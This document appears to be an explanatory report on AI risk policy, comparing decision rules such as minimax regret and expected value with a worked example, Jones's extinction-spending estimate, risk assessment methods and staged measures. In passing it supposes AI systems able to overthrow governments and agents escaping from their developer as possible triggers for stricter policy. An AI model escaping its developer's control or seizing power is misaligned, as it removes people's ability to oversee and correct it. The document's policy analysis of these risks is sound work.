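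Narayanan says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds unless there is a break with past trends, such as recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI agents failed their first test of open-ended AI research because expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. They still expect highly capable models to be widely available, and want resilience to become central to a "broad portfolio of defenses".

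Their opponents think there may be little time left to build it. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continue without a slowdown, AI systems capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, though they also might not. The two sides have moved closer on how companies should control their agents, but they still disagree about how soon AI could transform its own development and whether limiting access would help.

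### Everyday harms that build into a catastrophe

Both sides tend to treat everyday harms and catastrophes as separate problems, a division that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions. On the usual "decisive" view, a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe in a sudden, overwhelming event. On the "accumulative" view, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, gradually build up until they pass a critical threshold.

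*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how AI might cause several kinds of harm that make each other worse and together cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Suppose that disinformation has destroyed trust in health officials and a cyberattack has closed hospitals. A biological attack that the country could otherwise have contained might then spread out of control.

Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar future, so someone could accept much of their forecast and still worry about a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that harms such as inequality and democratic decline would be extremely serious, but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

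Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies the ways a space mission could fail. The paper does not estimate the scenario's probability, and it deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as by improving cyber defence. It therefore gives a reason to look for links between harms, but not evidence that the links are strong. Chin recommends looking for them with methods that examine a whole system, since small failures in closely connected systems can combine in unexpected ways.

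### Four ways to choose one measure

The worked example at the start compared audits (X), model testing (Y) and incident reporting (Z). Suppose that both harms are in scope, that the government can afford only one measure, and that experts disagree about whether the disaster's yearly probability is 0.1% or 0.01%. A measure's "regret" is how far its net benefit falls below that of the best measure at the same probability. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

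| Measure | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 0.01% | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 0.01% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: audits | +20 | +20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Y: model testing | +100 | −170 | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Z: incident reporting | +60 | −30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

**Best worst case.** Two cautious officials can both look for the best worst case and choose different measures, depending on how they calculate outcomes. One who compares net benefits chooses X, which gains $20 million under either probability but does nothing to prevent the disaster. Net benefit is measured against doing nothing, so the worst case is a year of wasted spending. An official who instead adds the remaining expected harm to the cost of the measure finds that the worst case for every option occurs at 0.1%. The totals are then $1,080 million for X, $1,000 million for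 Y and $1,040 million for Z, so this official chooses Y.

**Lowest chance of catastrophe.** An official who wants to minimize the chance of disaster also chooses Y, assuming the measures reduce its probability and not its size. Y cuts a yearly chance of 0.1% to 0.07%, while Z cuts it to 0.09% and X leaves it unchanged. This rule ignores cost, so the official would choose Y even if it cost $200 billion.

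An official who wants to avoid a large mistake in either direction chooses Z, which has the smallest maximum regret. Z is never the best choice, but it is at most $50 million worse than the best one.

The main objection to this rule is that the choice depends on which options are listed. Suppose a court rules model testing unlawful, so Y drops out. The best remaining choice at 0.1% is Z, with a net benefit of $60 million, so X's maximum regret falls from $80 million to $40 million while Z's stays at $50 million. The official now switches from Z to X, even though the option removed was one the official had already rejected. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding or removing options, so officials should settle the list before they calculate regrets and check whether small changes to it would change the choice.

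**Expected value.** An official who is willing to judge which experts are right can give the higher estimate a probability, q, and average the results:

X = 20

Y = 100q − 170(1 − q) = 270q − 170

Z = 60q − 30(1 − q) = 90q − 30

X is best if q is below about 0.56, Z is best from there up to about 0.78, and Y is best above that. These thresholds correspond to average yearly chances of disaster of 0.06% and 0.08%. The official does not need an exact figure for q, since Z is best for any value between 0.6 and 0.75.

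Because the disaster is so costly, even a weak link between the harms can also change the decision. Suppose the everyday harm makes the disaster more likely, so that halving the everyday harm with audits (X) also reduces the disaster's expected harm by 5%, and Z's smaller effect on the everyday harm gives a further 2% reduction. If the likelihood of disaster is 0.1%, X's net benefit rises to $70 million and Z's to $80 million. If it is 0.01%, X's net benefit is $25 million and Z's is −$28 million. X's maximum regret is now $30 million, compared with $53 million for Z, so an official who wants to minimise maximum regret switches to audits.

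### Jones's estimate for existential risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies expected value to human extinction. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. (The $1 trillion disaster in the worked example would be equivalent to 100,000 deaths.)

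The baseline calculation makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending on safety, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, realised once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds that the best policy would be to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years. This would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

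Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk ranging from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1% of output in 65% of them. One percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

Jones gives an approximate test for whether to spend anything. It multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the lives at stake in years of output. Spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. In the baseline it is:

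0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result falls to 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing. The estimate therefore still depends on the disputed probability, but it shows that someone can justify spending large sums without thinking extinction likely or valuing people not yet born.

The model's weakest assumption is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones chose a wide range for this effect because nobody has measured it, and the model does not specify what the government would fund. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars before finding out which projects work would be unwise, but the same uncertainty justifies paying for research to find out, which would cost far less.

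### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A well-known weakness of expected value is that even a tiny probability can outweigh everything else if the imagined loss is large enough. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year and would prevent a vast number of future people from existing, and that an official values those lives at $1 sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros). The expected harm is $1 trillion a year, so almost any measure against the disaster would look worthwhile.

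Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future should be a priority. In a chapter on it, Shulman and Thornley accept that one prominent longtermist argument implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk, which they say a democratic government cannot adopt as policy. They argue that governments should instead use standard cost-benefit analysis, and that it already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

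Counting only people alive today limits the estimated loss from extinction. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction is worth at most $80 million a year to the whole world. Removing a 0.1% yearly chance would be worth $80 trillion a year. The limit keeps far-fetched scenarios from justifying huge spending but still leaves a strong case for acting on probabilities like those that experts dispute.

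Another safeguard is to require evidence that a scenario has a plausible cause, as the European Commission does before officials can take precautions. Officials also need evidence that the proposed measure would reduce the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation might increase it. When it is unclear whether a measure would raise or lower a risk, multiplying its effect by an enormous loss produces a meaningless number.

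### Methods for real decisions

Real decisions involve more than two probabilities and three measures. Engineers often use probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in the Apollo space programme. For a nuclear power plant, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, estimate the probability of each step, and look for where a safeguard would help most.

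*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. Assessors start with a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, then trace how these could lead to harm. They put likelihood and severity into broad bands, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. The method is harder to use for AI than for a reactor because a model does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates and may fail in ways nobody has listed.

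Combining broad probability bands can produce an even wider range. Suppose that a disaster requires three independent steps, each with a yearly chance between 1% and 10%. The chance of all three is then between one in a million and one in 1,000. Model testing in the worked example breaks even at about one in 1,500, which lies within that range, so the assessment cannot show whether testing is worth the cost. It can still guide safety work, because if better containment makes one step ten times less likely, the total risk falls tenfold wherever in the range it started.

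Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed, starts with a proposed measure instead of a forecast. Analysts test the measure in many possible futures, identify the conditions under which it fails, and then try to improve it. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for climate change. In the worked example, analysts would find that model testing loses money if it prevents less than 20% of the harm, even at a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster.

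They might then redesign it. If testing only the few most capable models cost $40 million and prevented 15% of the disaster's expected harm, its net benefit would be $110 million if the likelihood of disaster were 0.1% and −$25 million if it were 0.01%. Both results are better than those for incident reporting, so officials who had been arguing about decision rules could agree to drop Z. In a paper on competition over AI, RAND treats resilience as a hedge of this kind, suggesting that countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could end up ahead.

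A robust measure can still fail badly in a future the analysts did not test. If the true chance of disaster were 1% a year, the original version of Y would have a net benefit of $2.8 billion, and choosing Z would forgo more than $1.8 billion of it. Analysts should therefore test futures they consider unlikely and state which ones they left out. Robustness also does not guarantee a good outcome, since the disaster could happen next year under any of these measures.

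Some risks may be too high to accept, whatever the benefits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for "intolerable" risks. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise adding a safety margin for errors in the estimates and settling for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Their first draft covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After workshops and the second draft of the EU's Code, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination.

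A threshold simplifies the decision, but officials still need an estimate to compare with it. If the threshold in the worked example were a 0.08% chance of disaster a year, only model testing would meet it on the higher estimate, while on the lower estimate the government could comply by doing nothing. Officials applying a safety margin would use the higher estimate. If the threshold were 0.05%, none of the three measures would be enough on that estimate, and the government would have to find a stronger one or stop the activity.

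Governments can also adopt staged measures, which become stricter when agreed evidence appears. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend deciding in advance which safeguards apply at each level of risk, and reassessing a system from before training until after release. They prefer numerical estimates where there is enough data, as in cybersecurity, where small attacks will probably provide evidence before large ones occur. For risks such as damage to fundamental rights, they suggest tiers based on how much of a harmful scenario has already happened.

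The next table applies this to the worked example over ten years. Under the staged policy, the government starts with incident reporting and learns after one year which probability is right. It then switches to model testing or audits. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Ten-year net benefit at 0.1% | Ten-year net benefit at 0.01% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X throughout | +200 | +200 | 800 |
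| Y throughout | +1,000 | −1,700 | 1,900 |
| Z throughout | +600 | −300 | 500 |
| Z, then Y or X | +960 | +150 | 50 |

The staged policy is nearly as good as the best choice in both cases. If the higher estimate is right, waiting raises the chance of disaster in the first year from 0.07% to 0.09%. The result depends on evidence arriving quickly. Policymakers would learn almost nothing from a year without a disaster, so the trigger has to be a step that comes before disaster, such as agents escaping from their developer or AI systems doing open-ended research without human help.

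Legislators should specify in advance what would trigger stricter measures and how to test for it, because each side will be tempted to interpret new events in its own favour. Recursive self-improvement is a natural choice of trigger, since both sides treat it as a possible turning point. But if progress became very fast after that point, Congress could not pass a law in time. The stricter measures would need to be law already, with trained staff and working tests, even if officials never had to use them.
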